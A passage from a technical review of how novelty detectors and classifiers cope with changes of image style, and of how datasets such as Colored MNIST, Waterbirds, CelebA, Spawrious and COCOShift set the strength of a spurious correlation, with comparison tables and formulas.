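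Two of their tests are conversions like those of Smeu and colleagues. They trained on the photographs in PACS and used its paintings, cartoons and sketches as the unseen styles, with each of the seven classes serving in turn as the only normal class. They also trained on MNIST's plain digits and tested on MNIST-M, which has the same digits on coloured patches. For the other two tests, they took images from MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured parts with and without defects, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and altered them by changing the brightness or contrast, blurring them or adding noise.

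The table compares RD4AD, a strong existing detector, with GNL, the method Cao and colleagues propose. Scores for unseen styles are averages over all the new styles or alterations.

| Test | RD4AD, seen style | RD4AD, unseen styles | GNL, seen style | GNL, unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec | 98.6 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 66.7 | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| PACS | 81.5 | 58.8 | 87.7 | 65.3 |
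| MNIST, one normal digit | 98.9 | 58.1 | 96.9 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, even digits normal | 88.7 | 51.7 | 88.6 | 58.5 |

The last two rows allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Making the even digits normal and the odd ones novel is an arbitrary split, because the even digits have no shared appearance. This split lowers RD4AD's score by about 10 points in the familiar style, though part of the drop may come from having five normal classes instead of one. Adding coloured patches lowers the score by another 37 points. In this test, at least, style does far more damage than the split and can by itself bring a good detector close to chance.

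PACS shows the same pattern with more realistic changes. KDAD, an older detector, has a ROC-AUC of 88.2 on photographs and 51.4 on sketches of the same classes. ROC-AUC is computed separately for each style, so it would not fall if training on photographs simply raised the novelty scores of all sketches equally. The change of style must have altered how the detector ranks the sketches against each other, so that, for example, a sketched house no longer looks closer to photographed houses than a sketched dog does.

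This explanation may not apply to DomainNet, where the detectors trained on four styles instead of one, though sketches alone could plausibly account for most of the near-chance scores. The shift to Australia is less likely to explain the fMoW scores, because satellite images of Australia differ less from the training images than sketches do from photographs. Near-duplicate classes, such as airports and airport hangars, may matter more in fMoW.

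### How GNL works

RD4AD consists of a fixed, pretrained "teacher" network and a "student" network that learns to reconstruct the teacher's features from a compressed version of them. The student is trained only on normal images, so a large mismatch between its reconstruction and the teacher's features suggests novelty, but an unfamiliar style also causes a mismatch.

During training, GNL makes two altered versions of each normal image and penalises the network if their features differ from those of the original. Cao and colleagues left out alterations such as shearing, which could turn a normal object into an abnormal one. During testing, GNL blends the feature statistics of a random normal training image into those of the test image, which makes a sketch's features more like those of a photograph.

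On PACS sketches, either change alone raises the score from 55.1 to about 57, and both together raise it to 62.4. But such scores are sensitive to the settings. When Cao and colleagues varied the weights of the training penalties, without the test-time step, the sketch score ranged from 56.8 to 60.0.

Cao and colleagues describe GNL as better than its competitors in all the unseen styles of PACS, but f-AnoGAN, a much older method, scores higher on sketches, at 63.8. It reaches only 61.3 on photographs and falls to about 50 on paintings and 52 on cartoons, so its sketch score doesn't show that it handles changes of style in general. Cao and colleagues also ran the older detectors on PACS with the settings they had used for MVTec. One of them, Deep SVDD, scored 40.9 even on photographs. Some of GNL's lead may therefore come from poor tuning of the older detectors.

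Scores also depend on how severe the change is. The MVTec scores in the table come from moderate alterations, the third of five levels. At the two highest levels of altered contrast, the competing methods lost 30 to 35 points, while GNL lost about 5 and stayed near 90. A researcher who reported only the moderate level would conclude that style hardly affects industrial inspection.

### More recent scores

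Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) repeated three of these tests with newer detectors and their own method, FiCo, in *Filter or Compensate*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025. They argue that GNL's student loses style information that the teacher keeps, so their features differ on an unfamiliar style even when the object is normal. FiCo adds small modules that restore the style information to the student's features before they are compared with the teacher's.

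These are their scores on PACS:

| Method | Photo (seen) | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.6 | 62.3 | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| RD++ | 86.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 60.6 |
| GNL, as first published | 87.7 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 62.4 |
| GNL, rerun | 87.5 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| FiCo | 89.7 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 62.3 |

SimpleNet is the best detector on photographs, the familiar style, and the worst on sketches, where it scores below chance. Anyone who chose a detector by its score on photographs would therefore pick the wrong one for this task.

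Detectors have improved slowly on the unseen styles. FiCo averages 66.9 over the three, against 65.3 for GNL as first published. On sketches, FiCo leads GNL by 4.2 points using the rerun score for GNL, but has no lead using the original score. The two groups that tested GNL on sketches got results 4.3 points apart, which is more than most of the improvements either group reports. On MVTec, FiCo averages 97.6 over the original images and the four alterations, so a paper that tested only on MVTec could make the problem look nearly solved.

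### Training on several environments

The PACS detectors were trained only on photographs, so they had no examples of how style can vary. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provided such examples. Its largest realistic test uses Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals that differ in staining, equipment and patients. Healthy tissue counts as normal and tumours count as anomalies. In one version the detector is trained on two hospitals and tested on the other three, and in another it is trained on three and tested on the other two.

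They added the same penalty to six existing detectors. With Z for the feature vector of an image and e and e′ for two environments, it is:

penalty = Σ MMD( p(Z | normal, e), p(Z | normal, e′) ), summed over all pairs e ≠ e′

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of vectors are. The MMD penalty is small if healthy tissue from every hospital produces the same distribution of features. The penalty needs a moderate weight because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same vector, which would make detection impossible.

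Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the balance with points that have three coordinates. A point is normal if its first two coordinates are equal, and the third shows only the environment. A detector should therefore keep only the first two. If it keeps just the first, it ignores the environment but can't recognise the abnormal point (1, 2, 1). If it keeps all three, it can recognise that point but also reacts to the environment.

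In averages over five runs on Camelyon17, the penalty raised ROC-AUC in unseen hospitals by 2 to 8%, and two of the detectors scored almost as well there as in familiar hospitals. The gains were larger on Waterbirds, at 5 to 15%. One kind of bird was normal and the other anomalous, and the training set had 3,498 normal birds on land and 184 on water. Carvalho and colleagues then compared a test set with only land backgrounds to one with only water. This is a sub-population shift, so it doesn't need the third background whose absence led Smeu and colleagues to reject the dataset.

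A third test uses digits whose colour, lightness, texture, position and size the researchers can alter. The two training environments differ in every factor, and the test environments change from one to four factors of the original appearance. All the detectors got worse with each additional change, but the penalty slowed the decline.

Because the training data contains no anomalies, the penalty can only make the features of normal images independent of the environment. Carvalho and colleagues suspect that this is enough when an image's style doesn't depend on whether it is anomalous. It might not be enough if, for example, one hospital's scanner also made tumours look different.

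They disagree with the 2022 iWildCam study about pretraining. In their experiments, environment-aware pretraining helped modern detectors little. They also object that it needs extra class labels, though this applies to IRM and LISA and not to EA-MoCo. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2022 detectors used fixed features from pretraining, whereas several of the newer ones keep training the network and may overwrite those features.

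### Full-spectrum scores

All the scores so far compare novel and normal images within a style. Full-spectrum detection, which pools the styles, is harder. Suppose new objects get higher novelty scores than familiar ones 90% of the time when the familiar objects have their usual style, but only 50% of the time when the familiar objects have a new style. If there are equal numbers of familiar objects in the usual and new styles, the pooled ROC-AUC is 70%.

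Zhang and colleagues built two such tests from ImageNet, with 200 and 1,000 familiar classes. They added three sets of images of familiar objects to the ordinary test images: 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur, a set of drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set of photographs. They kept the unfamiliar images from the standard test, so any difference from the standard result comes from the added familiar images.

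Detectors make mistakes even on the standard test. With 1,000 familiar classes and a ResNet-50, the best detector, ASH, scored 95.7 on clearly different images but 78.2 on similar ones. kNN scored 90.2 and 71.1. Zhang and colleagues found that the full-spectrum version is a serious challenge for every current method. Training the classifier on altered images helped in both versions. In the standard one, AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, raised ASH's score on similar images from 78.2 to 82.2.

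*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) supports these results. Corrupting ImageNet images shifted the scores of every detector it tested. The paper also discusses judging detectors by whether they catch a classifier's mistakes. By that standard, a detector is right to reject a blurred photo of a dog that the classifier would have called a cat, but a full-spectrum test counts the rejection as an error. The low full-spectrum scores may therefore come partly from sensible rejections, at least in systems that use the detector as a safety check on a classifier.

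### Comparing the studies

Detectors in all these studies lose accuracy when style changes, wherever there is a familiar style to compare with. The size of the loss can't be read across from one study to another, because the tests differ in almost every other respect:

| Test | Styles in training | Normal content | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Several cameras | Two groups of animals | A third group |
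| DomainNet | Four | 172 classes | 173 classes |
| fMoW | Four continents | 31 classes | 31 classes |
| PACS | Photographs only | One class at a time | The other six |
| Camelyon17 | Two or three hospitals | Healthy tissue | Tumours |
| Full-spectrum ImageNet | One main source | 200 or 1,000 classes | Images from other datasets |

RD4AD scores 55.1 on PACS sketches, and kNN scores 50.6 on DomainNet's sketches and doodles. These scores don't show whether training on four styles works better than training on one, because the detectors, their networks and the datasets also differ. DomainNet has 172 normal classes where PACS has one, and its random split separates mugs from cups.

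A fair test would train the same detector on one, two and three styles of a single dataset and always evaluate it on the same unseen style. The two versions of Camelyon17 come closest, but moving a hospital into the training set removes it from the test set, so the detector trained on three hospitals is evaluated on a different set of unseen hospitals.

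## How can a dataset be built so that its spurious correlation is tunable?

The converted datasets show that a change of style can reduce a detector's performance to near chance. But the strength of the link between style and content was fixed when the images were collected, so these datasets can't show how strong the link must be before a model relies on it. Measuring that requires a dataset in which the link can be made stronger or weaker while everything else stays the same.

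The simplest design has two classes and two styles. Suppose the classes are apples and pears, and the styles are photographs and paintings. The builder decides that photographs go with apples and paintings with pears, then sets a correlation level g, the probability that a sample's style matches its class. At g = 0.5, style carries no information about the class. At g = 1, every apple is a photograph and every pear is a painting. With n samples, half of them apples, the groups have these sizes:

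| | Photograph | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | gn/2 | (1 − g)n/2 |
| Pear | (1 − g)n/2 | gn/2 |

With g = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the two matching groups have 495 samples each and the two conflicting groups have 5 each. A classifier that uses only style is right on 990 of the 1,000 samples, and the other ten are the only evidence that this rule can fail.

With groups this small, the builder should fix the counts instead of drawing each sample's style at random. Random draws would give ten conflicting samples on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so two datasets built at the same level could easily have 7 and 13.

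### Simulated features

Data without images give the most exact control. The builder decides which quantities cause which, and a computer draws the numbers. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, give each sample three parts:

- invariant features, which are enough to determine the label
- spurious features, which agree with the label at a level between 0.5 and 1
- nuisance features, a long list of random numbers unrelated to the label

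The nuisance features allow a large model to memorise individual samples, as neural networks can with real images. Qiao and Low also add label noise as a second setting by flipping a share η of the labels at random.

Counting the samples a classifier must memorise shows how the two settings interact. With n = 1,000, g = 0.9 and no label noise, a classifier that uses only style must memorise the 100 conflicting samples, while one that uses only content has none to memorise. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the content classifier must memorise 250 samples and the style classifier 300 (75 conflicting samples whose labels stayed the same and 225 matching samples whose labels flipped). Relying on style then means memorising only 50 more samples than relying on content, down from 100 without noise.

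In general, the shortcut mispredicts n(1 − g)(1 − 2η) more training labels than the core feature does. The same expression appears in Qiao and Low's theorem on when training favours a classifier that relies on style. The theorem covers only linear classifiers with more parameters than samples, but it shows why g alone doesn't describe a dataset. Label noise reduces the shortcut's disadvantage, and a larger n increases it, even if g stays the same.

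Style is unrealistically easy to isolate in simulated data because it occupies its own columns. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) partly addresses this by using a rotation in some versions of its simulation to mix ten content features with ten style features, so that no column is purely either. Some versions also add a hidden variable that influences the features and the target.

Datasets can also differ in which variables the stated correlation level relates. *Robust OOD Graph Learning via Mean Constraints and Noise Reduction* (2025) sets label noise and correlation strength separately, but its correlation strength measures how closely the spurious features follow the invariant features, not the label. At a strength of 1, the invariant features completely determine the spurious ones, but the spurious features can still disagree with a noisy label.

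### Colouring: Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced, applies the same idea to images of handwritten digits. The construction has four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment.
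4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The flip probability in step 3 is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80%, 90% and 10% of the time, while the digit's shape agrees with it 75% of the time in all three environments.

The label noise in step 2 is what makes the shortcut attractive. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and a good classifier could ignore colour. With it, colour is the better predictor during training and the worse one in the test. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

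| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

If the two training environments are equally large, a rule that uses only colour is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test. A classifier trained in the ordinary way comes close to both accuracies, so it relies mostly on colour.

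*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image in the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and describes each environment by a pair of error rates, with shape first. The original training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). The paper also considers (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where shape is the better predictor. Colour is still strongly correlated with the label in these environments, but there is much less reason for a classifier to prefer it.

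The same levels of correlation can also have different causes. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) builds several variants. In one, the label determines the colour, as in the original. In another, the correlation comes from selection, because the builder keeps matching pairs of colour and digit with one probability and mismatched pairs with another. The selection probabilities are again 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In the selection variant, the probability of a label given the whole coloured image is the same in every environment, whereas in the original it changes. A robustness method that relies on detecting such changes could therefore succeed on one variant and fail on the other.

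Colored MNIST gives complete control over style, but the style is only a choice between two colours. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), who introduced the Spawrious dataset in a paper of the same name, consider Colored MNIST too simple to represent the complex backgrounds of real photographs.

### Cutting and pasting: Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds from two collections of photographs, one of birds, with a mask marking each bird's pixels, and one of places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they gave 95% of the birds in each class the matching background.

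Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. Carvalho and colleagues, whose anomaly detectors were trained on the landbirds, give the two landbird counts, and subtraction gives the last group:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

Unlike collecting photographs, pasting lets the builder change the level by keeping the same birds and giving some of them a different background. Other versions of the dataset were made this way. *AIM* (2025), for example, describes one with a level of 100%, in which both conflicting groups are empty. The training images in that version contain no evidence of whether the bird or the background determines the label.

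Sagawa and colleagues did not balance the two classes in Waterbirds, so landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Waterbirds on land therefore belong to both the rarer class and the rarer combination of bird and background, and either could explain poor accuracy on them. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of faces. Some of the apparent reliance on style may thus be a bias towards the larger class.

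Pasting also leaves traces, since the light on a bird may not match its new surroundings and an inaccurate mask leaves a rim of the old background. The object's size and position matter too. *Corner Cases* (2025) treats both as factors that control how strongly a classifier relies on the background. Its dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, shows each object at three sizes (56, 84 and 112 pixels wide), in the centre or the top right corner, and against its original background or a random one.

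A high correlation level doesn't guarantee that a model will use the shortcut. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) left Waterbirds out of its final evaluation because three large pretrained image models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation. The paper reports this informally, without a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to check that a baseline model fails on the conflicting groups before using the dataset to test a remedy.

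Rendering images from three-dimensional models avoids mismatched light and cut edges. *MAPS* (2026) covers 560 object classes and lets the user set the background's hue and saturation, four camera properties and three lighting properties. A builder could make any of these settings correlate with the class. The content would vary less than in photographs, since half the classes have four or fewer object models. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026), simulators also take a lot of human work to develop, and their images differ from natural ones.

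### Resampling labelled photographs: CelebA

CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities with labels for hair colour, gender and many other attributes. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour as the content and gender as the style. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the size of each group in the training set:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 22,880 | 1,387 |
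| Dark hair | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Here the builder can't create a missing combination and can only discard photographs. If blond women and dark-haired men count as the matching groups, and both hair colours must be equally common, the rarer groups limit the size of the dataset:

| Level g | Largest possible training set |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,548 |
| 0.75 | 11,096 |
| 0.90 | 27,740 |
| 0.95 | About 48,200 |

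The number of blond men (1,387) limits the dataset's size up to g = 0.90, and the number of blond women limits it at 0.95. Keeping the size the same at every level therefore means using 5,548 photographs, or 3.4% of the original training set. Ming and colleagues lowered the correlation in their own version of CelebA from 0.8 to 0.7 but no further, because the training set would have become too small for stable training.

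The name "CelebA" doesn't identify the task either. Following Ming and colleagues, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) uses grey hair as the label instead of blond hair, and gives the correlation between grey hair and being male as about 0.8.

Resampling keeps the images realistic but controls only the labelled attribute. Gender correlates with make-up, clothing and hair length, so changing the share of men changes these too. Sagawa and colleagues showed how closely such attributes are related in an experiment with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with gender labels and still 78.9% when they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four distracting attributes, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

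### Generating images from text: Spawrious

A text-to-image model can supply the combinations that a photograph collection lacks. Lynch and colleagues used one to build Spawrious, which shows four breeds of dog (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a prompt template with slots for breed, background, fur colour, pose and time of day.
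2. Fill in the breed and background the design requires, and choose the other values at random.
3. Generate an image with Stable Diffusion v1.4.
4. Have a second model write a caption for the image, and discard the image if important words such as "dog" are missing from the caption.

This produced 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background within a dataset. The filter catches images without a dog, but a caption that only mentions a dog doesn't confirm the breed. The image generator may also introduce patterns that the prompt doesn't control, such as brighter light in images of corgis on beaches.

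In the one-to-one design, each of the four breeds has its own background in training, and all four also appear on a shared background. In the "easy" dataset, 97% of bulldogs in the first training environment are in the desert and 3% are on a beach, which is the shared background. In the second environment, the percentages are 87% and 13%. The same percentages apply to the other breeds, with dirt, jungle or snow instead of desert. At test time, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed in training, so a classifier that relies on the background will be wrong.

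The many-to-many design links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. In the "hard" dataset, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches or in snow during training, and labradors and corgis only on mountains or in deserts. The background therefore shows which pair a dog belongs to, but not its breed. At test time, the two pairs swap backgrounds.

Each design comes in easy, medium and hard versions, which differ only in how backgrounds are assigned to breeds, not in the strength of the correlation. All three one-to-one versions use shares of 97% and 87%, and the correlation between groups is perfect in all three many-to-many versions. Lynch and colleagues tried different assignments and chose the final versions by how well an ordinary classifier did on them. They offer no theoretical explanation of why some assignments are harder.

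The assignment has a large effect on accuracy. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training drops from 72.2% on the easy one-to-one version to 65.7% on the hard one, and from 72.5% to 47.0% on the many-to-many versions. If a study changed which backgrounds it used along with the correlation level, the effect of the backgrounds could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the level.

Generating images is now fairly cheap. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a cost of $310.40 for 3,880 images from a commercial version of Stable Diffusion, or 8 cents each. At that price, a dataset the size of Spawrious would cost about $12,000.

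### Appending a corrupted label: clinical records

The same technique works on data without images. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) uses the records of 30,680 intensive care patients in the United States to predict from a patient's first 48 hours whether the patient will die in hospital. Three regions serve as training environments and the South as the test environment.

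To create a spurious correlation, they copied the true outcome into a new column and flipped each entry with a probability that depended on the region. This stands for a feature that predicts death well in some hospitals but not in others. The three training probabilities were always 0.1 apart, and the test probability was 0.9, so in the South the column was usually wrong. The table shows ROC-AUC in the South, in per cent:

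| Flip probabilities in training | Ordinary training | Best of seven robustness methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | 30.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| No added column | 87.9 | 87.6 |

The last row shows results without the added column. There, a model trained on the other regions did as well in the South as one trained in the South, so the region itself causes no visible loss and the fall to 30.5 must come from the column. The robustness methods helped noticeably only at the strongest correlation, where their scores were still below chance.

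In a second version, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues added noise to an existing measurement, the patient's weight on admission. The mean of the noise depended on both the outcome and the region. With the average strength of the correlation held constant, increasing the differences between regions raised the score of ordinary training from 38.8 to 55.6. The variation between environments is therefore a separate setting, which a builder has to report along with the average strength.

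The added column is easier to control than a background because it is separate from the rest of the record. For the same reason, it is a poor model of style in images, where a network must learn which pixels belong to the object.

### What does a stated level mean?

A paper may state a level as a probability, a correlation coefficient or an amount of information. With two equally common classes and two styles, these are easy to convert:

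correlation coefficient = 2g − 1

mutual information = 1 − H(g) bits, where H(g) = −g log₂ g − (1 − g) log₂(1 − g)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the style reduces uncertainty about the class. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely classes.

| Level g | Each conflicting group, n = 1,000 | Correlation coefficient | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
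| 0.60 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A "correlation of 0.9" is therefore ambiguous. Style carries 0.53 bits of information about the class if 0.9 is a probability, and 0.71 bits if it is a correlation coefficient.

Equal steps in g also add unequal amounts of information. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.03 bits, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.47 bits, about sixteen times as much. If a model's accuracy hardly changes up to g = 0.8 and then collapses, the model needn't have a threshold there, because most of the information about the class is added in the last few steps. Mutual information also doesn't show the direction of a correlation. Colour carries 0.53 bits about the label in both the second training environment of Colored MNIST and its test environment, although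 the correlation is reversed in the test environment.

The conversions fail when the classes are unequal. These values come from the group sizes and probabilities given above:

| Dataset | Stated level | Correlation coefficient | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, second training environment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Clinical records, flip probability 0.1, 11.5% deaths | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
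| CelebA, blond hair and gender | None set | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Waterbirds has a higher stated level than Colored MNIST, yet style carries almost the same amount of information in both. The 95% in Waterbirds is the share of each kind of bird on its matching background, but 98% of the birds on land are landbirds and only 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. The gap is larger in the clinical example. If 115 of 1,000 patients die and the column is 90% accurate, it marks about 104 of the patients who die and about 88 of those who survive, so only 54% of the marked patients die.

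Levels also can't be compared between datasets with different numbers of classes or styles. If the classes are equally common, each has its own style, and the conflicting samples are spread evenly over the other styles, a level of 0.5 gives 0.74 bits of mutual information between class and style with ten classes, but none with two. In the first training environment of the one-to-one Spawrious datasets, a level of 0.97 gives 1.94 of a possible 2 bits, because a breed's own background identifies it with certainty. With two classes and two styles, the same level would give 0.81 of a possible 1 bit.

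The correlation level depends on what counts as content. In the second training environment of Colored MNIST, colour matches the noisy label 90% of the time but the digit's true group only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. The difference matters in novelty detection, where the shape of a new object counts. COCOShift needs a different definition of the level because its training set contains only normal objects.

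### Correlation and severity

The correlation level is how often a style accompanies a class, and severity is how far that style departs from the usual one. A builder could put a faint tint on 99% of apples and 1% of pears, which is a strong correlation with a mild style, or cover every picture in thick fog, which is a severe change that is uncorrelated with the class.

*CNS-Bench*, a benchmark from 2025, varies severity continuously. It covers 100 classes and 14 changes, including cartoon, pencil sketch, heavy snow and fog. For each class and change, it trains a small add-on to a text-to-image model that works like a slider. The slider goes from 0 (no change) to 2.5, and the layout of the picture should stay much the same. All classes get all the changes, so style doesn't predict the class at any point on the slider. These are the accuracies of four models, in per cent:

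| Model | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 92 | 91 | 84 | 77 |
| CLIP, large | 87 | 87 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2, large | 92 | 92 | 89 | 86 |

The smallest ConvNeXt model beats CLIP by 5 points at scale 0 and trails it by 5 points at scale 2.5. A benchmark with only one level of severity would not have shown this reversal. This control takes a lot of computing. Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took about 350 more.

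Some datasets change both the spurious feature's correlation with the class and its variance at once. In the simulation in *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), the spurious feature has a different mean for each class in training and a variance of 1. At test time, its mean is 0 for every class and its variance is 9. This removes the correlation but also triples the standard deviation, so many test values lie outside the range seen in training. A model's errors could come from either change. Keeping the variance at 1 would isolate the effect of the correlation, and a second test with a larger variance could then measure the effect of the unfamiliar values.

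### What has to stay fixed?

A comparison of correlation levels is sound only if nothing else changes with the level. The number of training samples is the easiest thing to change by accident. Suppose a builder has the 1,000 apples and pears at g = 0.99 and wants g = 0.75. Deleting matching samples until the ten conflicting ones make up a quarter leaves 40 samples, while adding conflicting samples increases the total to 1,320. Either way, a difference in accuracy could come from the amount of data. Replacing matching samples with conflicting ones avoids this problem because n stays at 1,000.

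Class balance must also stay the same. Removing blond women from CelebA weakens the link between hair colour and gender, but it also makes blond hair rarer. A classifier may then recognise blond hair less often simply because it has fewer examples of it to learn from. Subsampling can also change the balance between styles. In another test, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues dropped patients at random to change death rates separately for men and women, aiming in one training region for 80% among men and 5% among women. If 100 of 1,000 men die, reaching 80% means keeping all 100 and only 25 of the 900 survivors, which removes most of the men from the data.

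The test set should be identical at every level of correlation, with enough samples in each combination of style and content. The proportions of these combinations affect average accuracy: a classifier that is right on 99% of matching samples and 60% of conflicting ones averages 97% on a test set with g = 0.95 but 79.5% on a balanced one. In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, then weighted the groups by their share of the training set to report average accuracy. A model trained the ordinary way averaged 97.3% but reached only 60.0% on the worst group.

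Papers don't always use the same Waterbirds test images or describe them correctly. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images, while *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* gives 6,993 test images, the sum of the two. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the test set as balanced across all four combinations, but Sagawa and colleagues balanced only the backgrounds within each kind of bird.

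The validation set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, needs the same care. In the clinical test with the strongest correlation, ordinary training scored 30.5 when Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues chose settings on data from the training regions, and 67.8 when they chose them on data from a separate region where the added column was pure noise. This 37-point gain is far larger than that from any robustness method in the same test. If the validation set becomes more skewed as the training set does, part of the apparent effect of the correlation level will come from worse settings.

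Even with these controls, the five conflicting apples at g = 0.99 may happen to be unusually clear or unusually odd. Building the dataset several times at each level, with different samples in the conflicting groups, shows how much of a difference between levels is due to chance.

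## How does tuning work when the training set holds only normal examples?

A correlation level usually relates styles to classes, but a novelty detector's training images all have the label "normal". In COCOShift, a synthetic dataset by Smeu and colleagues, the level instead describes how unevenly the normal images are distributed across background landscapes. The dataset comes in versions with levels from 50% to 95%.

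### Building COCOShift

The construction has five steps:

1. Cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which the outline of each object is known.
2. Take 45 scene categories from Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and group them into nine landscapes.
3. Paste the objects onto the landscape photographs.
4. Run CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on each merged picture and on the same cut-out over a white background. Keep the picture only if CLIP picks the right object from the list of classes.
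5. Remove normal training images from three of the five seen landscapes until the dataset reaches the chosen level.

The normal classes are ten foods (hot dog, cake, donut, carrot, sandwich, broccoli, banana, apple, pizza and orange). The novel classes are five electronic devices (remote, laptop, television, cell phone and keyboard) and seven pieces of kitchenware (bottle, cup, wine glass, knife, fork, bowl and spoon).

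| Landscape | Scene categories | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | Orchard, vineyard, farm, rice paddy, pasture | Seen, always full |
| Mountain | Mountain, snowy mountain, glacier, mountain path, crevasse | Seen, always full |
| Rock | Badlands, butte, canyon, cliff, grotto | Seen, thinned |
| Forest | Forest, rainforest, bamboo forest, forest path, forest road | Seen, thinned |
| Field | Cultivated field, wild field, wheat field, corn field, field road | Seen, thinned |
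| Lake | Lake, lagoon, swamp, marsh, hot spring | Unseen |
| Seaside | Beach, coast, ocean, boathouse, beach house | Unseen |
| Garden | Botanical, formal, Japanese and vegetable gardens, greenhouse | Unseen |
| Sports field | Soccer, football, baseball and athletic fields, golf course | Unseen |

The test set has 13,013 images in the unseen landscapes and 1,623 in the seen ones. It is the same at every level, so a change in score can't come from the test images.

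The builder can paste any food onto any landscape, because a pizza is as out of place on a glacier as in a canyon. But some of the landscapes already contain food. The farm group includes orchards and the garden group includes vegetable gardens, so a laptop pasted into an orchard may appear with real apples, which are a normal class. Smeu and colleagues rejected the Backgrounds Challenge partly for this reason. COCOShift probably has far fewer such cases, but it still has some. A cut-out bowl may also still contain food.

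### Setting the level

Smeu and colleagues describe the 50% version as balanced and say that in the 95% version the normal class is strongly correlated with some environments. They don't give a formula, but the image counts in their appendix are detailed enough to reconstruct one.

The balanced training set has 7,033 images in five landscapes, or about 1,407 each. Farm and mountain keep this number at every level. The appendix gives the other three landscapes about 400 images each at level 75, about 150 at level 90 and about 70 at level 95. With s for the level, "major" for the number of images in a full landscape and "minor" for the number in a thinned one, a simple rule fits:

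s = major / (major + minor), so minor = major × (1 − s) / s

At level 75, this gives 1,407 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 469 images in each thinned landscape. The rule can be checked against the published training totals:

| Level | Each full landscape | Each thinned landscape | Total by the rule | Published total | Share on farm and mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
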